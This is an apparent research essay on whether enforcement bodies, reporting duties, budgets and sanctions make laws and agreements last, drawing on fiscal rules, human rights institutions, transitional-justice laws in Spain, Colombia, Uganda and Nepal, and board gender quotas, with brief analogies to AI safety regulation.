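Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty (2017) studied three safeguards that negotiators can write into an agreement ending a civil war: a temporary government in which the former enemies share power, a procedure for settling disputes about the agreement, and verification that each side has done what it promised. They examined comprehensive agreements from 1989 to 2012 using the Peace Accords Matrix, a dataset of 34 accords. *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* draws on the same dataset and found that peace lasted longer when the parties carried out the liberal provisions of their accords.

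The parties carried out more of an agreement when it contained the safeguards. E-International Relations, an academic website, puts the increase at "more than 47%" for the three types together and gives no margin of error. The figure could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If agreements without safeguards reached 40 per cent implementation, the first would take them to 59 per cent and the second to 87. Either way, one can't credit the whole gain to verification, since power-sharing, one of the three types, is a political bargain and has little to do with checking.

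Selection could bias this result in either direction. Enemies who already trust each other may agree more easily on inspectors, which would make verification look more effective than it is. But enemies who deeply distrust each other have more reason to demand inspectors. Verification would then be more common in the hardest conflicts, and a simple comparison would understate its effect.

The authors think safeguards help by reducing suspicion between former rivals. Each side in a peace process also watches the other closely and can threaten to resume fighting. An AI safety law has no opposing side that can do this, so an inspector who stopped visiting developers might provoke no reaction.

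### Human rights institutions with stronger and weaker powers

A national human rights institution is a public body, such as an ombudsman or a commission, that monitors how a state treats people. Many can investigate complaints, though they often depend on a government or court to act on their findings. Almost 120 countries have one, partly because the United Nations has promoted them since 1993. The Paris Principles, a set of non-binding standards from 1991, describe how they should be designed.

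Linos and Pegram (2016) compared the Principles with the institutions governments designed, using data on 22 safeguards in 107 countries. Both democracies and authoritarian states closely followed the firmly worded parts. Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states either ignored the task or did less about it. Their data suggest that giving a task flexible wording may achieve no more than leaving it out. Precise language therefore seems to matter even in a non-binding document. However, the study measures how governments designed institutions, and a well-designed institution can still do poor work.

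Linos and Pegram's later article, *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), looks at that work and finds that formal safeguards "contribute greatly" to an institution's effectiveness, though the abstract gives no figure. The result held even under authoritarian governments and in countries moving away from authoritarian rule. This helps with the selection problem, because a dictator is unlikely to have created a strong watchdog out of commitment to human rights. Linos and Pegram also accounted for differences in wealth, democracy, trade and armed conflict, and found similar patterns when they changed the threshold for counting a country as a democracy. These adjustments can't remove every difference in political will, but they make it a less convincing explanation for the whole result.

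The power to handle complaints was especially useful because it helped an institution gain broad public support. Peru's ombudsman received 16,478 cases in 1997 and 130,616 in 2016, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?*, which attributes the growth to the office's success. A rising caseload can also mean that more people know about the office or that officials are treating people worse. Complaints depend on people noticing harm, so the lesson may not carry over well to hidden AI harms.

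An earlier study of human rights institutions around the world from 1981 to 2004 reached the opposite conclusion about institutional strength. Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez found that stronger institutions were "no more or less effective than their weaker counterparts". Having an institution was associated with fewer violations of physical integrity rights, such as torture, but not with better civil and political rights.

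In *Lessons from Research on National Human Rights Institutions*, Jensen (2018) fairly criticizes Cole and Ramirez for grouping together very different bodies. Classical ombudsmen, who investigate bad administration, often have little or no human rights mandate, so including them could hide the benefit of a strong human rights commission. Jensen also calls the finding "at best counterintuitive", but that is not evidence against it. He wrote the review for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which is itself a national human rights institution.

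The studies may also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Linos and Pegram asked what makes an institution effective, while Cole and Ramirez looked at countries' overall human rights records. An ombudsman could resolve thousands of complaints about pensions and hospitals each year without reducing torture in police stations.

Jensen also reviews work by Ryan Welch that comes closer to isolating the effect of an enforcement body on an existing commitment. Welch studied the UN Convention against Torture using data on 153 countries from 1981 to 2007. Earlier research by Oona Hathaway had suggested that torture increased after countries ratified the convention. Welch found that torture declined when a country had ratified it and had a national human rights institution. He argues that the institution causes the improvement by producing information about what the state is doing. But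 governments that set up such an institution may already be more serious about ending torture, so the selection problem remains a possible objection.

### Limits on government borrowing

Fiscal rules provide more precise evidence. A fiscal rule puts a numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Latvia, for example, must keep its public debt at or below 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). About 120 economies had at least one such rule at the end of 2024, up from five countries in the early 1980s, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*. A researcher can check in the public accounts whether a government kept its rule, and a government can't satisfy the rule by publishing a policy document.

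In *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, Reuter (2017) examined 51 rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Counting each rule once for every year in force gave 316 observations, and governments complied in 51 per cent of them. He used European statistics where possible because national politicians would find them harder to manipulate.

Compliance varied greatly with the type of rule. Governments kept 88 per cent of their debt limits, 45 per cent of their spending limits and 35 per cent of their balanced-budget rules. Compliance with debt limits may be higher because many of them are easy to meet. A country with debt of 30 per cent of GDP and a limit of 60 per cent can comply for years without changing anything.

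Reuter then estimated how each of several features of a rule affected the chance of compliance, holding constant the other features and the country's politics and economy. The European Commission grades enforcement on three steps: no specific body, a government body such as the finance ministry, and an independent authority or parliament. It grades monitoring in a similar way. Legal status has four steps: a political commitment, a coalition agreement, an ordinary law and the constitution. The table gives the change in the chance of compliance in percentage points. The brackets show 95 per cent ranges calculated from his standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate.

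| Feature of the rule | Comparing across countries | Comparing within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement body, one step stronger | +47 (31 to 63) | +27 (5 to 49) |
| Monitoring body, one step stronger | +17 (1 to 33) | +18 (−6 to 42) |
| Early warning of a likely breach | +29 (11 to 47) | +24 (−1 to 49) |
| Legal status, one step higher | −26 (−40 to −12) | −23 (−37 to −9) |

The right-hand column addresses part of the selection problem by controlling for everything about a country that stayed the same between 1995 and 2015, such as a public dislike of debt. The estimate for enforcement bodies falls from 47 points to 27 but remains statistically significant. Lasting national differences may explain some of the drop, and so may the smaller sample, since the method excludes countries whose compliance never varied.

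A change in a country's preferences over time would still bias the comparison. A government that took office after a debt crisis might both create an independent enforcer and cut spending, and the enforcer would appear to have caused the cuts. Reuter argues that voters' preferences change slowly. He also points out that a past breach can't explain the design of the rule it broke, since he treats every amended rule as a new one. But a government could still accept a strong enforcer because it already expected to comply.

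The size of the effect is also uncertain for other reasons. Two steps at 47 points each would add 94 points, which is impossible for a country that already complies half the time, so the 47-point figure is a rough average, not a forecast. Independent bodies were in charge of enforcement in only 13 per cent of the observations, or about 40. The observations also overlap, because a country below its debt limit one year will usually be below it the next. The true ranges are therefore probably wider than those in the table.

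Sanctions had no clear effect. Governments complied with 61 per cent of the rules with automatic sanctions or corrections and only 43 per cent of those with no prescribed response, but the difference disappeared once Reuter controlled for the other features. He says this is because nobody applied the sanctions consistently. The estimated effect of automatic sanctions was zero, give or take about 33 points, so a large benefit or a large harm is still possible. The estimate does fit deterrence theory, in which a penalty matters little if it is very unlikely to be imposed.

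Early warning systems seem to have helped governments keep the rule when the budget turned out worse than forecast. In Reuter's study of such years, a warning system was in place in 61 per cent of the cases where governments kept the rule and 32 per cent of the cases where they broke it. A warning system resembles a reporting duty in that someone has to compare performance with the target while there is still time to change course.

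Most surprisingly, governments were less likely to keep a rule in a statute or constitution than one in a coalition agreement when the rules were otherwise alike. Reuter suggests that parties feel more responsible for a deal they negotiated than for a law they inherited. A statute alone may therefore add little, even if it makes the promise harder to withdraw. Rules with a higher legal status also tended to have stronger monitoring, which partly offset the disadvantage. In the raw figures, governments complied with statutes 51 per cent of the time and with coalition agreements 56 per cent of the time.

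Evidence from Africa supports the finding on monitoring. In *Fiscal Rules and the Compliance debate*, Nandelenga and Ellyne (2020) studied 57 rules in 20 sub-Saharan countries from 1997 to 2016. Compliance averaged about 54 per cent. It was more likely where an independent institution monitored the rule and less likely where corruption was high. The results held when they used an instrument to address the selection problem. This approach could account for a change in a government's attitude that a within-country comparison misses, but it assumes that the instrument does not affect compliance in any other way, which researchers can defend but not prove.

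Larch, Jankovics and Busse view automatic corrections more favourably. They studied the Fiscal Compact, a 2012 agreement in which 22 EU countries promised to adopt mechanisms forcing them to adjust when their finances went off course. Countries with better-designed mechanisms complied better, as did those whose independent fiscal institutions appeared more often in the media. Reuter had mostly looked at whether a rule prescribed a response to a breach, so the difference in findings may mean that the details of the response matter more than its existence. However, economic growth could also make up for a less sophisticated design.

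### Following the same commitment for years

The original Beyond Words grades and the 2016 data on the design of human rights institutions each capture a single point in time, so they can't show whether effort faded. Survival analysis follows recommendations over time, but only until a government enacts them, so it would miss a reparations programme that opened and later ran out of money.

Measures of legal powers can similarly miss staff cuts. Linos and Pegram cite a 2012 report in the *Guardian* that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission was losing half its workforce. An index of legal powers would not change unless the law also changed.

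The fiscal studies are better suited to the question because they follow the same rules year by year. Reuter found no change in compliance as a rule grew older, with a range of about two percentage points a year in either direction. This range is consistent with a slow decline, since a loss of two points a year would lower compliance by 20 points over a decade. But the result is evidence against a sudden collapse after the initial enthusiasm fades.

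He also checked whether compliance fell when the governing parties were not the ones that had introduced the rule. He estimated that it rose by 4 points, with a range from a 12-point fall to a 20-point rise. Coalitional drift would lead to a fall, and the data are too imprecise to exclude a modest one. Elections had a clearer effect. Governments were about 10 points less likely to comply in a year with a national election, when keeping an old promise to limit spending is particularly hard politically.

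These figures measure results, not enforcement effort. A finance ministry could stop checking compliance with a fiscal rule during an economic boom and still comply because growth had raised tax revenue. An AI safety office could likewise reduce inspections for several years before an accident revealed that developers had stopped testing properly.

Formal weakening is even harder to see in the fiscal data, because an amended rule counts as a new one. From 2002 to 2005, Spain's rule required a balanced budget or a surplus. Its 2006 replacement allowed a deficit of up to 2 per cent of GDP when economic growth was below 2 per cent.

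## Case histories of transitional-justice laws

A case history follows a single law through elections, budget cuts and amendments, so it can show which part failed first and who let it fail. Statistics on hundreds of commitments seldom show this. Transitional justice has many case histories, partly because the United Nations sends experts to visit countries and report on them.

Pablo de Greiff, the UN's first Special Rapporteur on transitional justice, held consultations in five regions for his 2017 global study for the UN Human Rights Council. The earliest truth commissions had the narrow job of establishing facts and tracing victims, and in his judgement they mostly did it. Governments later asked commissions to cover longer periods and more subjects without giving them more powers, and acted on fewer of their recommendations. Many governments also copied institutions from countries with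 working courts and ministries, such as Argentina and Chile, even where a civil war had left their own in ruins, and hardly anyone checked the results.

De Greiff (2014), in *Promotion of truth, justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence*, described an implementation gap "of scandalous proportions" in reparations, which are the payments, pensions, health care, apologies and other benefits that a state owes victims. Most victims of serious abuses received nothing. De Greiff's successor, Salvioli (2023), in *Financing of reparation for victims of serious violations of human rights*, cites data showing that only about 15 per cent of transitional societies have implemented reparations.

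Both men had a mandate to promote these measures. Their reports are good evidence of what governments failed to do, but weaker evidence that a better-drafted law would have changed the outcome. Four national histories make it easier to judge whether it would have. The table shows what each country had at the start. Uganda's commitment was a peace agreement, not a statute.

| | Duty | Body | Reporting | Money | Sanction |
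|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2007 | Help relatives find graves; remove symbols of the dictatorship | A victims' office inside the government | No regular report | Yearly grants | No fines |
| Colombia, 2011 | Register and compensate victims of the armed conflict | A dedicated agency, the Victims' Unit | Yearly reports to Congress | Agencies must budget for the cost | Disciplinary action against officials; court orders |
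| Uganda, 2007 | Set up a war-crimes court, a truth body and reparations | A working group and a division of the High Court | Reviews with donors | Almost all from donors | None |
| Nepal, 2014 | Investigate wartime killings, disappearances and other abuses | Two commissions | Final reports to the government | Government budget | Prosecution, if the government passes a case on |

### Spain: a law that lost its budget

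Spain's Historical Memory Law deals with the victims of the Civil War of 1936 to 1939 and of General Franco's dictatorship, which lasted until 1975. The official text, BOE's *Ley 52/2007, de 26 de diciembre* (2007), declares the politically motivated court convictions of those years illegitimate and improves some pensions. It requires public authorities only to "facilitate" the search for missing people in mass graves when relatives ask, which leaves the search itself to the relatives. Victims could obtain an official declaration of reparation, but this gave them no right to compensation. None of the law's 22 articles has a heading about penalties or regular reports.

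In the first four years, the government published a map of 2,382 graves, which experts believe hold the remains of more than 45,000 people. By 2011, according to the government, most of the symbols and monuments on its inventory had been removed.

The conservative People's Party won the general election of November 2011. De Greiff's 2014 UN Human Rights Council report on a visit to Spain found that the budget for carrying out the law, including exhumations, had been cancelled since 2011. In 2012 the government closed the victims' office and moved its work to a division that also handled pardons. It said that the division was already doing the same job and that fewer people were applying. Victims' associations replied that people had stopped relying on the state because it did so little, and that they had to locate remains and search archives themselves.

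Work stopped on the parts of the law that needed money every year, although Spain's parliament had not repealed it or cut back its duties. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances*, based on a separate visit in 2013, also lists the lack of a budget and of a national search plan among Spain's main problems.

Ending the exhumation grants altogether looks more like a choice about priorities than a way to save money. They were a tiny item in the national budget, and a government that only needed to save money could have halved them. Still, the recession may also have contributed, along with the change of government. Spain was in a deep recession and cutting spending of all kinds, and regional memory programmes in Aragón, Asturias, Cantabria and the Balearic Islands stopped too, some for political reasons and some for lack of money.

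The drafting made that choice easy because it gave no official a duty to find anyone, so nobody was in breach when the searches ended. The removal of symbols went better, probably because an exhumation programme needs archaeologists and DNA tests every year, while a statue only has to come down once and a later government would have to put it back to undo the work.

After the Socialists returned to power in 2018, they amended the 2007 act by decree-law, BOE (2018), so that they could remove Franco's body from the Valle de los Caídos, a state monument. The 2007 act already banned political events there, but his tomb remained in the middle of the basilica, covered in flowers. The government moved the body in October 2019, after the Supreme Court rejected his family's challenge.

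Spain's Democratic Memory Law (*Ley 20/2022, de 19 de octubre, de Memoria Democrática*, BOE) replaced the 2007 act in October 2022. It makes the state itself responsible for searching for the missing, creates a specialised prosecutor and allows fines of up to €150,000. Its articles also include a catalogue of banned symbols, a procedure for removing them and the withdrawal of public subsidies.

These additions fill most of the gaps in the older act, although parliament still approves the funding each year. A hostile government could cut the grants again, but it would now be neglecting its own duty rather than just declining to help, so it might have to weaken the law openly. Aragón's parliament did this at regional level in February 2024, when it voted to repeal the region's own memory law.

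### Colombia: an agency, a registry and a very long queue

Of the four cases, Colombia's Victims' Law of 2011 poses the greatest challenge to the view that bodies, reports and budgets are enough. The country had been at war with guerrillas and paramilitary groups for about half a century. An earlier law, from 2005, described payments to victims as "solidarity" rather than something the state owed them. De Greiff notes that for years people harmed by soldiers or police could not use the administrative programmes, because the state accepted responsibility only after a court judgment.

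The 2011 law covered both groups. It created a single national registry of victims and the Victims' Unit to run the programme. A monitoring commission, which includes the state's auditors and victims' representatives, reports to Congress every year. The family of someone who was killed or disappeared was to receive about $13,000, or 40 times the monthly minimum wage. Salvioli says government agencies had to include the costs in their budgets and give them priority. He recommends Colombia's effort as an example to other countries, despite its flaws.

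The Unit has operated since 2012. When Congress passed the law, officials expected roughly four million victims, but by 2021 the registry held more than nine million names. About seven million of these people were alive, traceable and eligible for help, and the Unit had paid compensation to a little over one million. At that pace, paying the rest would take more than fifty years. The law was due to expire in 2021, but Congress extended it by ten years.

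Much of the backlog is due to scale. In 2015, Kathryn Sikkink and colleagues at Harvard found that Colombia's programme covered a far larger share of the population than any other programme they compared it with. Most people on the registry had fled their homes, and the fighting displaced more people while the Unit was paying earlier victims. Paying six million people an illustrative $4,000 each would cost $24 billion. Even an inspector with wide powers could not find that money.

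Colombia's courts faced the same limit. Anyone in Colombia can bring a *tutela*, a quick claim to protect a constitutional right, and a great many victims did so because the Unit would not tell them when they would be paid. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ordered the Unit to adopt a clear procedure. The Unit then began to prioritize applicants who were old, seriously ill or disabled. The order changed who was paid first but did little to reduce the number of people waiting.

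The wait was also partly a political choice, because Congress could have shortened it by voting more money. De Greiff finds that, above a certain level of wealth, political will seems to affect the size of reparation programmes more than income does. Some relatively rich countries have paid much less than some poorer ones. It is hard to say how much faster a more determined Colombian government could have gone, because no comparable country has tried to compensate a seventh of its people.

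The law's design does seem to have helped the programme survive. Iván Duque became president in 2018 as a critic of the peace agreement with the largest guerrilla group, yet the Unit stayed open and the law's extension passed during his term. In Spain, a change of government had ended the funding within months. But Colombian victims are a huge group of voters, so their numbers may have protected the programme more than the law's drafting did.

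Colombia's other achievement is that its shortfall is visible. Its backlog is notorious because the state counted the victims. Spain has no official census of the victims of its civil war and dictatorship, so nobody can calculate how many people its 2007 law left without help. Comparing the two countries' figures would make Colombia look like the greater failure, even though it had done much more.

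An AI safety office can also build up a backlog if the law fixes its staff size and the number of models it must examine doubles, even though it doesn't have to pay millions of victims.

### Uganda: eleven years of drafting

In Uganda, funding came before legislation. The 2007 agreement between the government and the Lord's Resistance Army promised a war-crimes court, an inquiry into abuses, reparations and a role for traditional justice. According to Macdonald, the negotiators wrote it in haste, largely to keep the International Criminal Court at a distance and the peace talks going. The rebel leader, Joseph Kony, never signed the final peace agreement, but the government still undertook to prepare the legislation, and donors were quick to fund it.

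A judge announced plans for the court in July 2008, and a working group of 50 members began designing the rest. In 2011 Denmark paid for two advisers inside the government because donors worried that nobody there was pushing the work forward. The next year, officials drafted a reform plan for the justice sector. The first two drafts left out transitional justice, and officials added it only after donors asked about the omission. A UN official told Macdonald that the final wording resembled a "cut and paste from various donor manuals".

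A first draft of the national policy followed in 2013, and civil society groups called it rushed and incoherent. In 2016 donors graded progress "unsatisfactory". The final draft circulated in 2017, and in March 2018 an official described it as "more or less on its way to cabinet". The cabinet approved it in June 2019, twelve years after the agreement. It became government policy but did not give victims a statute to rely on.

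Uganda therefore had a working group, regular reviews and steady foreign funding, but no sanction. Donors could give a bad grade, but Macdonald explains that they avoided confrontation because they had long held up Uganda as a development success and needed it as a partner against terrorism. The government also had a good reason to delay. Its soldiers had abused civilians during the war, and a truth commission with real powers would have investigated them as well as the rebels.

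The war-crimes court did get built, partly because donors found a court easy to fund and point to. Macdonald calls this "isomorphic mimicry", in which an institution copies the outward form of a successful one without doing its work. By early 2019 the court had brought only one war-crimes case, against a mid-level rebel commander, Thomas Kwoyelo. It convicted him in August 2024 and sentenced him to 40 years in prison, about sixteen years after the judge's announcement. The verdict is a reason not to dismiss the court as a façade, but it also shows how little a body achieves when its host government would prefer it to stay inactive.

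Uganda's problem was a lack of willingness, which a better text might not have fixed. Donors would probably have solved a shortage of money or expertise.

### Nepal: a court that could block but not build

Nepal's government and Maoist rebels ended a ten-year war in 2006 with an agreement that promised a truth commission. Parliament took until 2014 to pass an act setting up two commissions, one for disappearances and one for other abuses. The act allowed them to recommend amnesty even for grave crimes. The former rebels and the parties that had fought them now shared power, and neither side wanted trials.

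Victims challenged the act in the Supreme Court, which struck down the amnesty provisions in February 2015. Two years later, the UN Human Rights Council study noted heavy criticism of the act but expressed hope that the ruling would let the commissions do useful work.

The commissions began in 2015 with two-year terms, which the government kept extending. Victims submitted more than 60,000 complaints, but the commissions had completed very few investigations when the last commissioners left office in 2022. The government had considered paying between 500,000 and one million rupees to the family of each person killed or disappeared. In 2017, as Salvioli recounts, it announced that it would distribute shares in a state-owned power company instead, although families who need money for food or school fees can't easily use shares.

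The government meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to reverse its ruling. The court refused in 2020, and parliament took four more years to amend the act. The amendment of August 2024 rules out amnesty for the most serious crimes, including rape, deliberate killing of civilians and enforced disappearance. It provides for a special court and a fund for victims, but lets prosecutors ask for much lighter sentences. The government appointed new commissioners in May 2025, over the objections of many victims' groups to the selection process.

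Nepal's judges could remove a clause from the statute in one judgment, but they had no staff to investigate 60,000 complaints. The government would have had to supply the staff, and it had lost in court. A court ruling therefore protects a law much better against formal weakening than against delay. Without the 2015 judgment, the commissions could have recommended amnesty for the crimes that mattered most to victims.

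### Funds without money, and money without payments

Some failures resulted directly from a lack of money. Kenya created a "restorative justice fund" for victims in 2015 but never put anything in it, according to Salvioli. Tunisia's 2013 law provided for a "dignity fund" to be financed with public money and assets recovered from the former dictator's circle, but the government did not put it into operation. Sierra Leone's truth commission proposed mineral revenue and a special tax as sources of funding. The government adopted neither, and the programme came to depend mainly on a grant from a UN fund.

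De Greiff compares funding reparations through a special trust fund with funding them through a line in the yearly national budget. Countries with budget lines have done significantly better. He suspects this is partly because creating the line shows commitment, which is the selection problem again. A government that has decided to pay will write the sum into its budget, while one that hasn't can set up a fund and hope somebody else fills it. Still, any member of parliament can see that a budget line is zero, whereas an empty fund lets a government appear to have acted.

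South Africa is an exception because it had the money. The act that created its truth commission also created a President's Fund, to which parliament and foreign governments contributed. The commission proposed paying each victim about $2,700 a year for six years, or roughly $16,000. The government instead made a single payment of less than $4,000 to each recipient, and a large share of victims received nothing. The fund kept growing through interest and investments.

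South Africa also had a sanction that it rarely applied. People who confessed fully to political crimes could receive amnesty, and those without it were supposed to face prosecution. The commission granted 849 of 7,112 applications, but prosecutors showed little interest in pursuing the rest. The threat of trial was meant to persuade people to tell the truth, but the amnesty process yielded less information than its designers had hoped.

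A law that guarantees generous funding can still fail if nobody supervises the spending. Rwanda created a fund for survivors of the 1994 genocide and required the state to give it 6 per cent of its annual income. Critics have accused the fund's managers of corruption and incompetence.

Governments that don't pay reparations usually blame poverty. De Greiff finds this suspicious, since most of those that call reparations unaffordable have never tried to estimate the cost. He also counted 46 countries that had foreign help between 1979 and 2006 to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life. Only eight of them had set up any reparation programme for victims, and none had completed one. Part of the difference is that donors will pay for disarmament but expect a state to fund its own reparations. Victims also pose no threat comparable to that of former fighters, who can go back to war if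 nobody looks after them.

### Courts and victims' groups in place of an enforcement body

Argentina and Chile eventually carried out duties that politicians had blocked, mostly through ordinary courts. Argentina tried the leaders of its military dictatorship in 1985, then stopped prosecutions through amnesty laws in 1986 and 1987 and pardoned officers in 1989 for fear of a coup. Families persisted, and judges first held "truth trials", which could establish guilt but not punish anyone. The Supreme Court later declared the amnesty laws unconstitutional because the constitution ranks treaties above ordinary statutes. By the time of the UN Human Rights Council study, courts had convicted 695 members of the armed forces and police and acquitted 74.

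Chile never repealed its 1978 amnesty decree, but its judges worked around it by reasoning that a kidnapping continues until the victim is free or someone finds the body. A disappearance that began under the dictatorship could therefore still be going on long after the period the amnesty covered. Chile also paid reparations from its regular budget and extended them to more groups of victims over the years. In 2023 it set aside $276 million for them.

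In these countries, independent judges, victims' groups and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights filled the role of a dedicated enforcement body. The judges could issue orders that governments obeyed. Victims' groups gathered evidence for decades, and in Argentina the grandmothers of stolen children recruited American geneticists to help trace the children. The Inter-American Court repeatedly ruled that amnesties for such crimes were inadmissible, which gave national judges a precedent and families another place to take their cases. Foreign institutions also sometimes supplied money. Riggs Bank in Washington, where investigators found accounts belonging to the former dictator Augusto Pinochet, paid $9 million for his victims to avoid legal action.

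The substitutes were slow and didn't work everywhere. Nepal's Supreme Court was sympathetic to victims, but they had no regional human rights court to turn to. In Spain, relatives and associations led most of the progress on disappearances, according to UN News' *UN experts urge Spain to do more to ensure justice for relatives* (2013). They could raise money and dig, but they could not open a classified archive or start a prosecution. The UN experts found that no criminal investigation was under way and no one had been convicted, though many of the relatives were already very old.

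All of these campaigns also began with people who knew that someone had harmed them, whereas a skipped AI safety test might stay hidden until an accident. By then the company might have deleted its test records, unless the law had required it to keep them. Such a requirement costs little, and it would let courts or victims act later even if the safety office had failed.

### Why these histories don't give a failure rate

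A case history can show when a law weakened and who made each decision. Spain stopped the grants and closed the office without changing the law's text. Uganda never wrote the duty into law. In Colombia, the agency did its work but fell further behind as the registry grew.

We don't know how common each pattern is, because researchers choose cases that are dramatic or well documented. A law that officials quietly carried out is unlikely to prompt a study with 121 interviews or a UN mission. The same country can also be cited as a success or a failure. De Greiff's own list of 25 countries that have implemented some form of large reparation programme includes Spain, Colombia and Nepal.

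The four countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one clause. Colombia had a dedicated agency and Spain did not, but Colombia also had a recent war, millions of living victims and a court used to giving orders to ministries. A fairer test would compare laws with similar aims, in similar places, that differ mainly in how the state enforces them.

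## Laws with similar aims and different enforcement

Researchers can compare two laws with similar aims but different enforcement, or they can follow a single law before and after a legislature adds a penalty, which keeps the country and most of its politics the same. The two methods work best together. If two countries improve at the same pace until one adds a penalty and pulls ahead, the gap between them is a rough estimate of the penalty's effect.

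This comparison is rough because legislatures rarely change one thing at a time. The selection problem also remains, since a country that adds a penalty may care more about the goal. With only two laws to compare, a single unusual event, such as a recession, could explain the whole difference in outcomes. Still, the laws on boardrooms and supply chains bind companies, unlike most of the laws in the cross-country statistics and case histories.

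### Women on company boards in Norway and Spain

In December 2003, Norway's parliament passed a law that would require women and men each to hold about 40 per cent of the seats on the boards of public limited companies, the legal form a Norwegian company needs to list on a stock exchange. The exact number depended on the size of the board, so a board of three needed one woman and a board of five needed two.

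The quota would apply to privately owned companies only if they had not voluntarily appointed enough women to their boards by the end of 2005, according to Eurofound's *Rules on minimum gender representation on company boards come into force*. The Norwegian School of Economics' *Female board members lead to stock market boom* reports that 80 per cent of the companies concerned still fell short that year.

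Norway's cabinet made the gender quota for company boards compulsory in December 2005 and gave existing companies two years to meet it. Companies that refused could ultimately be forced into liquidation, as Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2020) recount in *Valuation effects of Norway's board gender-quota law revisited*. Bøhren and Staubo (2013), in *Does mandatory gender balance work?*, date the penalty to June 2005, when parliament passed the law a second time.

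Spain's equality act of March 2007 had almost the same goal. It required large companies only to try to reach a balanced board by 2015, and it had no penalty for those that didn't. The main incentive was that public bodies could favour companies with good equality records when awarding contracts.

The table gives the share of board seats held by women. The Norwegian figures come from Teigen (2012), in *Gender Quotas on Corporate Boards*, and cover all public limited companies. The Spanish figures are rounded, come from the European Commission, and cover only the largest listed companies.

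| Year | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12% | 4% |
| 2006 | 18% | 4% |
| 2007 | 25% | 6% |
| 2008 | 36% | 8% |
| 2009 | 40% | 10% |
| 2010 | about 40% | 10% |
| 2011 | about 40% | 11% |

Women's share of board seats in Norway rose from 6 per cent in 2002 to 9 per cent in 2004. It grew by about two percentage points a year before the penalty and by seven points a year in the four years after it. Spain's share was 6 per cent when its act passed and 10 per cent three years later, a pace close to Norway's in the voluntary period. By the 2015 deadline it was about 19 per cent. *Gender Quota for Boards of Corporations in Spain* also found few women on the boards of listed companies until 2013, and some change after that. Spain's largest companies did reach roughly 40 per cent by 2023, and in 2024 parliament made the target binding for listed companies.

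Norway's quota was cheap to enforce because it needed no new enforcement body. The National Business Register already checked that companies had lawful boards, and courts had been able to dissolve companies since 1977. A company that fell short got a warning and could then be fined before anyone considered dissolving it. Teigen reports that companies corrected their boards after the register pointed out the problem. The authorities gave 72 companies a few extra weeks, until the end of February 2008, and all of them had complied by April. When Bøhren and Staubo were writing, no court had dissolved a company for breaking the rule.

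Norway's egalitarian culture does not explain the jump well, because the culture came first. The country had used quotas for public committees since 1981, yet women still held only 9 per cent of board seats in 2004. A better objection to crediting the penalty is that it arrived together with the binding rule. Norwegian companies might have obeyed the rule even with a modest fine or no penalty.

France and Britain offer a little more evidence. In 2011 France passed a board quota for women. Appointments that broke the rule were void, and directors could lose their fees. Women's share of board seats at its largest companies rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to about 36 per cent in 2015, so a country can get fast results with penalties much milder than liquidation. Britain had only a voluntary target of 25 per cent, which a government-backed review set for the biggest listed companies, and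 a hint that a quota might follow. Women's share there rose from 12.5 per cent in 2011 to about 26 per cent in 2015, twice Spain's pace.

### Companies that left the quota's reach

Some companies may have avoided Norway's gender quota for boards by changing their legal form. The law didn't cover private limited companies, and an unlisted public company could become one with two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. The number of public limited companies fell from 554 in 2003 to 229 in 2021, according to Kjønnsforskning.no's *Gender quotas on corporate boards?* (2023).

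Bøhren and Staubo found that 51 per cent of the companies that existed in 2003, and did not later merge or go bankrupt, had switched legal form by the time the quota became binding. Companies with few women on their boards were more likely to switch. If the quota drove them out, full compliance in April 2008 covered only about half of the companies the law originally targeted.

Eckbo and colleagues disagree about the cause. They searched news reports and press releases and found that every listed company that left the exchange did so through a takeover, a merger or bankruptcy. Among unlisted companies, those furthest from the quota were no more likely to convert than others in the same year. Comparing companies within a year removes the general trend, which Bøhren and Staubo had not removed. But it would also hide a real effect if the quota pushed out companies of every kind at once, and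 most companies were short of women in 2005. Cathrine Seierstad, a management professor, also doubts that the quota caused the exits, according to an interview with Kjønnsforskning.no. Some exits clearly had another cause, because financial companies gained the right to convert a year before the quota became binding.

Exits can't account for the rise in women's share. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar, whose figures Bøhren and Staubo cite, found that women held 165 board seats when the law passed and 592 in 2008, while men's seats fell from 1,516 to 938. If the number of women had stayed at 165, the number of men would have had to fall to about 260 to produce the same percentage.

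How large a penalty Norway needed depends on what compliance cost, which economists also dispute. Ahern and Dittmar estimated that share prices of companies with all-male boards fell by about 3.5 per cent when a minister first announced his support for a quota, on a Friday in February 2002. Eckbo and colleagues reran the analysis day by day and found that the fall came on the Monday, after the minister had withdrawn his support. The fall was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for share prices tending to move together. If they are right and the quota cost shareholders little, a small fine might have been enough to secure compliance.

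The law increased the number of women on boards but changed little else. In the survey of directors that Teigen reports, 93 per cent of board chairs were men, and few boards had more women than the law required.

### Reports on forced labour

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement each year on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. In an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the Home Office described the section as a way to let consumers, investors and civil society scrutinise companies, which means it relies on outsiders to point out problems.

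The act sets no deadline and only lists topics that a statement "may" cover, so a company can lawfully omit all of them. A company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The Secretary of State can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but no government has done so, according to *Modern Slavery Act*, by the law firm Travers Smith.

Norway's government never had to use its heaviest sanction either, because companies complied after a warning. In Britain, many companies didn't comply and nothing happened to them. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that more than a third of eligible companies were in breach, and a 2021 report by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre put the share at about two in five. According to the passage of the review reproduced in the Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, businesses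 and campaigners broadly agreed that the causes were a lack of enforcement and penalties, and confusion about what the law required.

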